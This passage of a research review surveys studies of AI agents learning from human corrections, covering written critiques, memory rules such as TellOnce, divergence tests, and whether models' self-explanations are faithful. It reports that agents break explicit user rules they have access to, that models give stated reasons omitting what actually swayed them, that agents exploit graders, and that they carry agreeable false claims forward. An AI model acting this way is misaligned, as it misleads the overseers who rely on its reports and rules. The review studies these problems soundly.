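The gains were largest on the puzzles, which the model had rarely solved before training. A model that solves 5.8 per cent of its puzzles needs about 17 attempts to get one success to learn from, but with a critique it can also learn from failed attempts. The gains were smaller in mathematics, where the test problems came from a different collection than the training problems, and in the other kinds of writing, since the model had practised only on stories.

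Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence that only reported whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had eight billion, so besides explaining the mistake, a critique could also have conveyed some of what the larger model had learned about solving the puzzle.

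Self-distillation would work less well for the held invoice. In a mathematics problem, the revised answer usually includes the corrected working, so training on it also teaches the model what the critique corrected. The invoice agent's revised answer would only be "hold", so training on it would discard the comment unless the agent also wrote down the reason. Predicting critiques avoids this problem because the model learns to produce the comment itself, though an agent could learn to predict the supervisor's objection without using it to make decisions.

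Written feedback can also help train a reward model, or grader. This is hard because an agent trained against a grader tends to find outputs the grader overrates. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this problem in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using short stories written by the small model Qwen3-8B. The grader started from the same model. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed review of each story and then giving it a score.

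As the stories changed, graders trained on the full reviews kept agreeing with the expert much better than graders trained only on the scores, whose agreement fell quickly. With the full reviews, the agent improved about 80 per cent as much as it would have by training directly on the expert's scores, using up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. This is some evidence that explanations help a grader judge unfamiliar work, since the agent keeps producing stories unlike those the grader learned from. But Claude wrote its reasoning before it chose a score, so the reasoning could influence the score. A person who decides first and explains afterwards may give a less useful explanation.

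### Explanations the agent writes for itself

Most expert decisions come without comment, so an agent could try to work out the reasons itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested one such method, which they call self-reflection. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the agent proposes some actions of its own. The researchers carry out both the expert's action and the alternatives to see what each leads to. The same language model then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and is trained to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action.

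In one example, a shopper wants a shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, while the agent would have chosen a $30 red one. The model writes that the red shirt matches the colour preference but exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues hope this will teach the agent to check constraints in other purchases too.

They used three small models to compare this with imitation, which trains on the expert's actions alone. On held-out versions of three kinds of task, self-reflection did better in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.1-8B, for example, success on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulation rose from 63.3 to 72.7 per cent. When the researchers withheld tools or information that the agent needed, or made the context much longer, success rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent.

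It is less clear that the explanations produced these gains. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method without explanations, in which the agent first learned to predict the result of each action and then imitated the expert. Its average gain across the same nine comparisons was 4.8 points, compared with 4.6 for self-reflection. Seeing the results of alternative actions may therefore matter more than explaining them, although self-reflection did clearly better on some tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget.

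In another comparison, the model explained the expert's actions without seeing the alternatives or their results, and training on these explanations worked less well than plain imitation. Llama 3.1-8B's success rate at online shopping was 47.3 per cent with plain imitation, 25.0 per cent with these explanations and 58.2 per cent with self-reflection. Zhang and colleagues think the explanations contained invented facts.

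Even with the evidence, the explanation is only the model's guess. In the shirt example, the guess is probably right because the shopper's request includes the budget. The invoice agent would have much less evidence. In a simulation, "pay" would lead to a completed payment and "hold" to a waiting one, and neither result would show why the supervisor preferred to wait. If the supplier was a fraud, evidence of that might appear only weeks later. The agent could still write a convincing explanation about the new supplier, and training would reinforce that explanation along with the correct decision.

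### How far a comment should apply

Agents can also apply a comment too widely or too narrowly. Klissarov and colleagues show two leading models responding to the message "be concise" after a long answer. One shortened the answer, while the other promised to keep its future replies short but left the answer unchanged.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured how a comment affects requests it wasn't meant for. They used 100 comments with a limited scope, such as one asking for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. With a comment in its prompt, Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 0.677 for following the comment on relevant requests, where 1 would mean following it much better than before. But its behaviour on other requests changed by 0.503, where 0 would be ideal, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the comment only where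 it was relevant. When the model first reasoned about whether the comment applied, the unwanted change fell to 0.246, but the score on relevant requests fell to 0.402.

Their own method used three sets of requests: ones the comment applied to, ones that only looked related, and unrelated ones. GPT-4 wrote the first two sets, and the third came from an existing dataset. For the Python comment, the first set included a request to write a queue in Python, and the second included a question about whether Python or Julia was more popular. They trained the model to follow the comment on the first set and to keep its original answers on the other two. This reduced the unwanted change to 0.150, while the score on relevant requests was 0.563.

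GPT-4 had to infer the scope from the comment, but the right scope depends on the reason behind the comment. Another of their examples is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." If the boss has an old email program that displays emojis as empty boxes, the agent can use emojis in a chat message to the boss, but it should avoid them in emails to anyone else with that program, and probably avoid tick marks and arrows too. If the boss instead finds emojis unprofessional, the agent should also leave them out of the chat message, but it can use a tick mark in an email. The user would write the same sentence in both cases, so GPT-4 could not tell which set of requests to generate.

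Newer models still apply preferences too widely. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a memory file containing facts about a user and preferences such as a humorous tone, then asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. GPT-5.2 applied 41 per cent of the unsuitable preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 per cent. One message to a loan officer began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall all the preferences, so forgetting did not cause the errors. Letting models reason before they answered made them apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

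An instruction to use only suitable preferences helped much more than it had with Mistral 7B. It cut the error rate to 22 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 13 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and both models still applied about 85 per cent or more of the suitable preferences. Zhou and colleagues found that agents also make the opposite mistake, often failing to follow stored rules that do apply. *MemCalib* (2026), a benchmark covering health, coding and general assistance, tests for both mistakes by comparing how much each remembered item influenced an answer with how much it should have.

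Yoon and colleagues tested only cases where people would clearly agree on what was suitable. A model can often get these right from general knowledge of manners, without knowing why the user has a preference. The email to the boss is harder because good manners don't determine whether a tick mark is acceptable.

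## Studies of agents that learn from people's corrections over many tasks

A long series of corrections might show why a user dislikes emojis, though one comment about them can't. If a person corrects many different pieces of work, some of those pieces should help distinguish between possible reasons, as the approved $400 invoice did. In two studies from 2026, researchers gave agents a series of corrections from the same person and tested how well the agents did new work.

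### Twenty tasks with the same person

Wang and colleagues recruited 30 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Half were doctoral students in computer science, who used the agent to write abstracts for research papers from the title and introduction. The other half had professional experience in data analysis and used the agent to draw charts as web pages. In each half, five people worked with an agent that stored text after every task, five with one whose weights changed after every task, and five with one that never adapted.

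For the agents that stored text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read what the person had done and updated two files. One contained facts and preferences, such as a liking for simple wording, and the other listed steps for doing the work. The researchers trained the agents whose weights changed with direct preference optimisation, which taught each agent to prefer the version it had reached with the person's help over its own first attempt. The training solutions contained only the resulting work, not the person's messages.

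Claude also drafted a rubric for each task, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. It revised the rubric after each round of corrections, and the person could change anything that looked wrong. The researchers used the final rubric to score the agent's first draft, which it had produced before the person gave any feedback on that task. They scored an unadapted agent's draft and the final human-assisted version with the same rubric. Afterwards they tested the agents on 30 held-out tasks without any help. The table gives the percentage of criteria met.

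| Task and method | Unadapted | Adapted | With human help | Held-out, unadapted | Held-out, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, stored text | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Abstracts, changed weights | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Charts, stored text | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Charts, changed weights | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

In every row, adaptation closed about half of the gap between the unadapted agent and the human-assisted version. That is a good result for 20 tasks, especially since the average includes the earliest ones, when the agent had learned almost nothing. All the gains were statistically significant, but each row comes from only five people, and the tests treated about a hundred pairs of drafts as independent observations. One or two people who corrected unusually consistently could account for much of a row's gain.

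### What the agents absorbed and what they missed

Wang and colleagues sorted the criteria by theme. They counted a gain when the adapted agent met a criterion that the unadapted one had failed, and a gap when the adapted agent failed a criterion that the human-assisted version met. They used these counts to calculate how much of people's expressed expertise the agents had absorbed on each theme.

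| Theme | Examples of what people wanted | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts: surface form, terminology | A single paragraph of 150 to 250 words, abbreviations spelled out at first use | 70–74% |
| Abstracts: context specificity, problem framing | The right concrete details, an opening that sets up the research problem | 42–43% |
| Charts: HTML conventions | A self-contained file that opens without errors | 94% |
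| Charts: accuracy of the data | Bars and error bars that match the specified values | 75% |
| Charts: colour and emphasis | Colours with a consistent meaning, highlights on what matters | 40–50% |

An agent can follow the rules in the first row without knowing why they exist. An abstract of 240 words is short enough whatever the paper is about. But a preference in the second row calls for a different decision each time. Suppose an expert replaces "large improvements" with "12 per cent fewer errors". The agent could learn to include a number, but the next paper may contain forty. Knowing why the expert picked the error rate, perhaps because it answered the question that opened the abstract, would help the agent choose one.

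Colour raises a similar problem. Someone who makes one bar in a chart orange has decided what readers should notice, but the next chart has different bars and a different point. Wang and colleagues suggest that framing and context require implicit judgment that depends on the situation and is hard to transfer with a few examples.

The agents absorbed three-quarters of what people wanted on data accuracy, even though the right values also change with every chart. Those values were in the instructions, whereas what the agents missed seems to have depended more on the expert's purpose, which the instructions often leave out. This is the study's best evidence that corrections transmit surface rules more readily than reasons.

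This evidence is still indirect, because choosing a good opening is harder than counting words, and a model could fully understand the expert's aim and still choose badly. A grader may also judge openings less reliably than word counts. Wang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving some agents the experts' reasons in writing and checking whether those agents did better on the weak themes.

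Stored text and changed weights led to similar results across the themes, including framing, where text might have helped because it can preserve a reason in words. But the instructions for the memory file asked Claude for concise lines that each began with "Fact:" or "Preference:". This format suits a line such as "Preference: open with the problem" but has no obvious place for the reason, perhaps that reviewers otherwise lose interest. The second file contained procedures, much like the tutoring steps that GPT-4o extracted in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

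### What people did without saying it

Wang and colleagues examined how much people taught by editing the work, the plan or the criteria rather than by sending messages. Using the sessions with agents that had never adapted, they created one set of notes from everything people had done and another from only the messages they sent.

Notes from messages alone raised the score from 80.8 to 81.9 per cent for abstracts and from 66.4 to 68.0 per cent for charts. Notes from all actions raised it to 84.9 per cent for abstracts and 75.6 per cent for charts. About three-quarters of the improvement for abstracts, and more than four-fifths for charts, therefore depended on actions other than messages.

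People evidently fixed many things that they never mentioned in a message, which fits the idea that much expertise is tacit. But revised criteria and the inline comments that people could attach to abstracts were also in words, so the comparison doesn't isolate silent edits. It also doesn't show whether any of the messages contained a reason.

### Rubrics that come from corrections

Wang and colleagues had good reason to build the rubrics from people's corrections. When Claude wrote a rubric from the task instructions alone, the agent's unaided first drafts scored 98.3 per cent for abstracts and 88.7 per cent for charts. The same drafts scored 82.3 and 66.4 per cent on the rubrics built from corrections. These lower scores are more believable because people later revised the drafts, often several times.

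Participants had also written their own rubrics, each a single list meant to cover all the tasks of one type. These caught about as many failures in the abstracts but far fewer in the charts. As with TEIRESIAS, people may be helped by having a particular mistake to respond to.

But a rubric made from corrections can contain a surface rule instead of the reason behind it. Suppose a person changes a chart's red and green bars to blue and orange because some readers are colour-blind. Claude might add the criterion "uses blue and orange" to the rubric and "prefers blue and orange" to the agent's notes. If the next chart needs four colours, the agent could use blue, orange, red and green and still meet the criterion. The person could have corrected the criterion, but might not have noticed a problem because they had wanted blue and orange.

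The same model wrote the notes and the criteria, so if it misinterpreted a correction the same way both times, the agent would get credit for the error. The criteria addressed flaws in the adapted agent's drafts, so they may have missed some of the unadapted agent's different flaws, which would bias the comparison in the unadapted agent's favor.

The held-out scores are even less of a test of whether the agents learned people's reasons. Nobody corrected the agents' work on those tasks. Claude wrote the rubrics from each person's own general list and a summary of their earlier criteria, and the instructions for the summary included a request for general, reusable items. The rubrics therefore favour rules that are the same in every task, which the agents had learned best.

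Criteria written by a model can be as good as an expert's. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, compared model-written rubrics with rubrics approved by the software's maintainers. The model's rubrics covered 90.9 per cent of the maintainers' criteria, but only 59.8 per cent of the model's criteria appeared in the maintainers' rubrics. Experts who reviewed the model's additional criteria often agreed with them. A model-written rubric can therefore include sensible requirements that the expert hadn't thought of, which makes it a better checklist but a less accurate record of the expert's thinking.

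The agents in Wang and colleagues' study learned something about individuals. About 70 per cent of a typical person's criteria also appeared in most other people's rubrics for the same task. Adapted agents improved by 0.3 to 8.8 percentage points on these shared criteria and by 6.2 to 19.6 points on the personal ones. One such personal criterion was whether an abstract should list its points, which one expert liked and another avoided. Each may have had a good reason. An agent that learned only these preferences could satisfy either expert, but it couldn't tell a third person which kind of abstract benefits from a list.

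### How TellOnce turns a complaint into a rule

Zhou and colleagues found that agents could repeat a rule in their plan and then break it, so they built a system called TellOnce to prevent this. It leaves the agent's weights unchanged and uses language models to make rules from users' complaints, such as "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

1. A model reads the message and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. An ordinary request such as "Refactor this file" doesn't.
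2. Using the recent conversation, the model works out what the user rejected, what is still acceptable and what might apply to later work. It has to support this with exact quotations from the user.
3. The model compares the result with the existing rules and adds, revises or replaces one. "Be detailed this time" leaves a rule about short answers alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. If the scope remains unclear, the complaint doesn't become an active rule.
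4. TellOnce saves the requirement with its scope, its conditions, any exceptions and the feedback that supports it.
5. If possible, the system also prepares a check. A short program can enforce a word limit, but a rule that needs interpretation requires a language model. The system tries the check on three to nine invented cases, including violations and cases where the rule doesn't apply, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if every result agrees.
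6. In later tasks, the agent sees the rules that seem relevant. The checks can run before an action, after a file changes and before the final reply, and they can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work.

The scope and exceptions address a weakness of ordinary memory, which is that agents apply comments too widely or too narrowly. In a test with 192 instructions, the system rejected all 48 that were meant for a single task and kept 113 of the 120 it should have kept. Two model judges agreed that it had captured the behaviour, scope and conditions correctly for 105 of those 120.

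### What happens to the reason

TellOnce has no separate field for the reason behind a rule. If the user writes, "Clean up the debug files, because the deployment script uploads everything in the folder," the saved feedback can include the explanation. But Zhou and colleagues say the agent receives the rule with its type, scope, conditions and exceptions, and they don't list the supporting feedback. The agent may therefore never see the reason, even when it is saved in the rule library.

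In TellOnce's example, a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why code contains a workaround. One such comment says that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. TellOnce creates a check that passes if the agent rewords this comment and fails if the agent deletes the explanation but keeps the retry.

The rule preserves the explanation of the workaround but leaves out why the user wants it preserved. The user presumably worries that another programmer will see a pointless-looking retry and remove it. If the agent writes a new workaround, it can leave the code unexplained without breaking the rule, because there is no existing comment to preserve. An agent that knew the user's concern would add an explanation.

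Conditions and exceptions can partly replace a reason, but the user has to supply each one, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. But requiring every rule to rest on the user's own words prevents the system from inventing a reason. This precaution is sensible because Llama became much worse at online shopping after training on explanations it had apparently made up.

### Rules in view and rules that the agent follows

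To measure the gap between having a rule and following it, Zhou and colleagues collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 occasions when an agent had acted against a correction. They turned 19 of these into the test tasks, with 29 checks, and used the other 123 to build the rules and memories.

Giving the agents the full list of rules raised compliance only from 31.6 to 55.0 per cent. Giving them only the relevant rules led to almost the same result, 54.0 per cent, which suggests that the length of the list was not the problem. Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when the rules stated when they applied and how to assess compliance, and a checker used those criteria.

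This last comparison changed the form of the rules and also added the checker, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. An agent that deletes its debug files only after a checker flags them hasn't learned to tidy up. That may be good enough for the company using the agent, as long as the checker always runs and covers the right cases.

The exact percentages depend on one user's habits. Zhou and colleagues also chose preferences that had repeatedly caused friction, so these were probably harder for agents to follow than a typical correction.

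### Results with simulated users

The main experiments replaced this user with language models that played three people with different preferences. The simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase, and the agents then did new tasks without corrections. In one test, ClawArena, agents answered questions and did jobs in a workspace whose files changed. In the other, MemoryArena, they planned group travel. The table shows the percentage of responses that broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

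| Model and test | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, workspace | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, workspace | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, workspace | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

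Checking made a substantial difference in the workspace but very little in travel planning, where the written rules alone had already prevented most violations. So a written rule can be enough in some kinds of work. Haiku, the weakest of the three models in the workspace, gained little there from written rules alone, and it still broke a preference in more than two-thirds of its responses with the full system. TellOnce had no consistent effect on the quality of the work itself.

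Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the simulator imitates people, using 790 moments from five researchers' real conversations with agents. The simulator recognised 95 per cent of the moments when a researcher objected, but its objection matched the researcher's actual preference only 67 per cent of the time. Predicting that an expert will object is evidently easier than predicting what the expert will object to, and predicting the reason is presumably harder still.

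In a separate test, a simulated user gave general help with 60 programming tasks instead of expressing personal preferences. On 49 new tasks, the quality of the agents' first attempts rose only from 36.4 to 38.2 points for Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for Sol. Less of this feedback about how to solve problems carried over than feedback about personal preferences. Wang and colleagues similarly found that judgment about framing carried over less well than word limits.

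### Failing to learn and failing to act

The two studies suggest different explanations for a repeated mistake. The agent in Wang and colleagues' study may never have acquired the expert's judgment about what matters in a particular chart, whereas the agent in Zhou and colleagues' study broke the rule while having access to it.

The explanations can overlap. Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the notes contained a relevant line when an agent failed a criterion, so some of the missing expertise may have been in the notes. Searching the notes for each failed criterion would show whether it was. An agent that fails despite having the relevant line needs a reminder or a check, but if the line is missing, a checker built from the same notes would miss the problem too.

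The themes that were easy for the writing agents look harder in Zhou and colleagues' results. Most of their checks concerned habits that a person can state in one sentence, much like the surface rules for abstracts. The full list of rules removed only about a third of the agents' failures, whereas Wang and colleagues' adapted writing agents absorbed 70 to 74 per cent on surface form and terminology. The figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the agent could achieve with human help, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately picked habits that agents kept breaking. But even a rule that needs no judgment can be hard to follow through a long programming task.

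### Corrections to agents in everyday use

Records of real work support Zhou and colleagues' finding. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The most common complaint, in 38 per cent of 16,118 episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. The model attributed 74 per cent of these violations to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. It attributed only about 4 per cent of all episodes to lost context. These attributions are uncertain because "failure to follow" was the category used when no other cause fit, and the model agreed with human experts about causes only 72 per cent of the time.

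Problems also tended to recur. If a session contained one, the next session in the same project had a 52 per cent chance of containing one too, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. Corrections that didn't last would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult project or a demanding developer. Tang and colleagues didn't trace individual corrections from one session to the next.

Users often correct the agents they work with, but the agents rarely ask about the corrections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that users pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Their collection of almost 18,000 sessions grew out of one that Tang and colleagues also used, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

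Many developers write lasting instructions into a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared such files from 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents made. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others never. Small samples may explain part of this split, because half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes. The study covers only instructions that a program can check from the finished files, so it can't show whether agents exercised the sort of judgment that Wang and colleagues found hard to transfer.

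Checks outside the model seem to help with real instruction files too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system, ContextCov, that raised compliance from 67.0 to 88.3 per cent by turning the rules in these files into such checks. It also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 per cent of their choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. A check would make this problem worse by enforcing the outdated rule more strictly. If the file had given the reason for the rule, the agents might have recognised that it no longer applied.

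Correcting a mistake that an agent has saved can require editing its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that agree with a user's claim and carry it into later conversations. In one agent system, later failures fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent when the user took the claim back in conversation. Editing the agent's notes reduced them to 30.3 per cent. A supervisor who notices that an agent has saved the wrong reason for a held invoice should therefore tell the agent and also correct the note.

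A deployment at the delivery company SF Express comes closest to recovering experts' unstated knowledge from corrections. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, recorded two auditors who decided appeals about liability for damaged parcels, and had a language model derive 62 rules from the recordings. Five models averaged 69.2 per cent correct with these rules and 70.3 per cent without them. The researchers then repeatedly grouped the errors by cause, revised the rules and kept only changes that left previously correct decisions correct.

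Eight rounds of this revealed three pieces of knowledge that the first rules had missed. For example, the auditors understood that headquarters could act on an appeal without accepting the appellant's request, but the first rules treated any action as acceptance. This distinction is much closer to a reason than a preferred colour is, because it explains why similar-looking cases should end differently. The result suggests that corrections can reveal the kind of judgment that Wang and colleagues' agents missed, if someone analyses the errors together instead of saving each correction as a preference. The analysis took about 70 hours of experts' time, although an automated version later produced similar results for a few dollars a round.

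The company ran the rules as an ordinary program for 22 days while auditors continued to review every case. The program was right on 77.3 per cent of the appeals that the researchers had set aside beforehand. Approving every appeal would have been right 76.6 per cent of the time, though it would have caught none that the auditors rejected. The three discoveries were real knowledge about the auditors' work, but the rules apparently still lacked most of what distinguished a bad appeal from a good one.

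## Tests and self-reports that show whether a reason was learned

A divergence test needs cases where the supervisor's reason and the surface rule lead to different decisions. Ordinary invoices would show little about what an agent had learned, just as ordinary appeals showed little about what SF Express's program had learned.

### Building a divergence test

Testing starts with a list of rival reasons. For the held invoice, these are the amount, the new supplier, the end of the quarter and the missing purchase order, plus anything else the agent's notes mention or a second supervisor can think of. People will still miss some. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 applications for jobs, loans or university places and guess what might sway a decision. Tests on seven models then confirmed some influences that earlier manual studies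 hadn't covered, such as formal writing and fluency in Spanish.

Another test uses matched cases. Someone copies a real invoice that has an order attached and removes the order from the copy. If the agent's decision changes, the order made the difference, unless the edit changed something else too. Removing the order also shortens the file, so the test needs a control copy that keeps the order but loses an irrelevant page. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why this control is needed. Small language models chose among candidates described in short profiles. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a rival's profile changed the models' choice more often when they had just rejected that rival than when they hadn't mentioned that rival.

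Changing one feature at a time can miss a reason that combines features. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier tests for this and uses real cases that differ in up to two features. A few invoices with two changes would cover the case where a supervisor objects only when the supplier is new and the order is missing.

The supervisor then decides every case without seeing the agent's answers, and these decisions should form the answer key. A supervisor who sees "pay" beside an invoice may approve it without checking, and the key would then partly reflect the agent's judgment. The key shouldn't be based on what the stated reason predicts, because that reason may be incomplete. If the supervisor pays an old supplier's invoice that has no order, for example, the stated reason left something out, and it is better to find this out before scoring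 the agent.

The test cases have to stay out of the agent's training, memory and instructions, because an agent that has already seen a case may pass by remembering it. Once someone corrects the agent on a test case, the company needs a new one.

### An agent that scores 48 and 21

Suppose the supervisor held invoices because they had no purchase order, and the surface rule is "hold invoices from new suppliers." The rule and the reason disagree on 50 test invoices. Of these, 25 come from new suppliers with an order, which the supervisor paid, and 25 come from old suppliers without one, which the supervisor held. In an invented result, the agent gets 48 of 50 ordinary invoices right, but only 21 of the 50 where the rule and the reason disagree.

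The score of 48 shows that the agent can read an invoice and usually does what the supervisor would do, but the agent could get that score by following either rule. The score of 21 shows that the agent doesn't reliably decide by the purchase order. If it did, and made mistakes as rarely as before, it would have scored about 48 again.

A score of 21 out of 50 is closer to guessing than to following the surface rule. Tossing a coin would produce 21 or fewer correct answers about one time in six, while an agent that went by the supplier alone would have got nearly all 50 wrong. Several quite different agents would get about half of these cases right.

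| How the agent decides | New supplier, order attached (25) | Old supplier, no order (25) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds if the order is missing | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Holds if the supplier is new | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds if either is true | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Holds only if both are true | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Guesses when the two conflict | about 12 | about 12 | about 25 |

The company should therefore look at the two groups separately. If the 21 correct decisions are 20 holds and one payment, the agent has probably learned to hold anything with either feature, which would annoy new suppliers but lose little money. If they are 20 payments and one hold, the agent is paying invoices that nobody authorised.

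Test results can also have causes unrelated to which reason the agent learned. The agent may overlook an order on page six of a file. The company can check for this by asking separately whether each file contains an order. The agent may also have the right rule but fail to follow it, as agents in the TellOnce study often did. Its answers may vary from run to run, so each case needs several runs. The scoring can also be wrong. Rastogi found that in 17.1 per cent of the responses that could be checked, one program for reading models' answers had returned the option the model had just rejected.

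The score also needs a baseline from before the corrections. If the agent scored 5 then, it learned a good deal from the corrections, though not enough. If it already scored 21, the test detected no learning from them.

### Asking the agent for its reason

It takes days to build such a test but only seconds to get an agent's explanation of any decision. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave early evidence that those explanations can be unreliable. The researchers added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

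Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers, the part a busy supervisor would read. These rates depend on how they are counted. In a comparison Young cites, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

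Newer models have the same problem. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in four attempts when it didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 named an influential suggestion in 10 per cent of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so in 55 per cent, but it also named the suggestion in 23 per cent of cases where it had made no difference. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, and the figure for Opus comes from 126 cases.

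Training can make these self-reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on its own answers, after correcting the final line to match what their tests had shown. Its balanced accuracy, which weights influential and harmless suggestions equally, rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. But the skill was partly specific to the kind of information used in training. A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting when it had relied on a tool's output, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

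Unlike a hint, which is visible in the prompt, a surface rule is learned in training, and nothing in the invoice identifies it as the cause of the decision. In one example closer to this case, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two copies of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one because of the applicant's debts and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would have seemed sensible on its own. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but when the decision flipped, the model cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time.

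### Testing the reason that the agent gives

If an agent gives a missing purchase order as its reason for a hold, the company can attach one and ask again. Rastogi tried this on models that gave a fact missing from a candidate's profile, such as a date of death, as the reason for rejecting that candidate. In the main comparison, supplying the fact moved the choice towards the candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect wasn't statistically significant with three other models or with a longer list of candidates. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were plainly wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

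*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) made the opposite change by deleting facts that models had cited. Six models, most of them small or old by current standards, answered 150 medical exam questions and cited the clinical facts behind each answer. Deleting a cited fact changed the answer only 23.3 per cent of the time, so a cited fact is a poor guide to what would change the decision. The models may still have used the other facts they cited, because several symptoms often point to the same disease, and a model that uses all of them can reach the same diagnosis without one. Similarly, a supervisor might hold an invoice because of both a missing order and a suspicious amount, and keep holding it after the order arrives.

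Explanations are still informative. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

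The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Most of it didn't require self-knowledge, because explanations from a different model that had made the same decision helped almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other models.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reviewer who read just the first answer would probably have accepted the principle, because only the swapped case showed that GPT-5.2 did not follow it consistently.

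An agent's explanation therefore can't replace a divergence test, but it can help build one. If the agent says it placed a hold because the supplier was new, that reason belongs on the list of rival reasons, and the next test case should have a new supplier with everything in order.

### Explanations that keep up with new behaviour

A model's accurate explanation of its own behaviour may become wrong after further training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. They got the training answers by running the original model with and without the hint. They also kept the model's behaviour close to the original during training, though it still drifted. When this drift changed the correct explanation, the model described its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time, despite having trained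 only on descriptions of its old behaviour.

They then trained the model on the answers to new nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but not on any explanations of those answers. The model correctly described the effect of removing a hint on 90.5 per cent of these questions. On other nonsense questions, for which it had trained on neither answers nor explanations, its description matched its behaviour 79.8 per cent of the time.

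On the held-out questions, the model followed the hint when there was one and otherwise picked almost at random. A correct description had to include that random-looking pick, so general knowledge wouldn't have helped. Guo and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations:

- A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions described the new model's behaviour only at chance level.
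- The new model's picks were spread almost evenly over the four options, and it did well both when removing the hint changed its answer and when it didn't. It couldn't have succeeded by repeating one stock reply.
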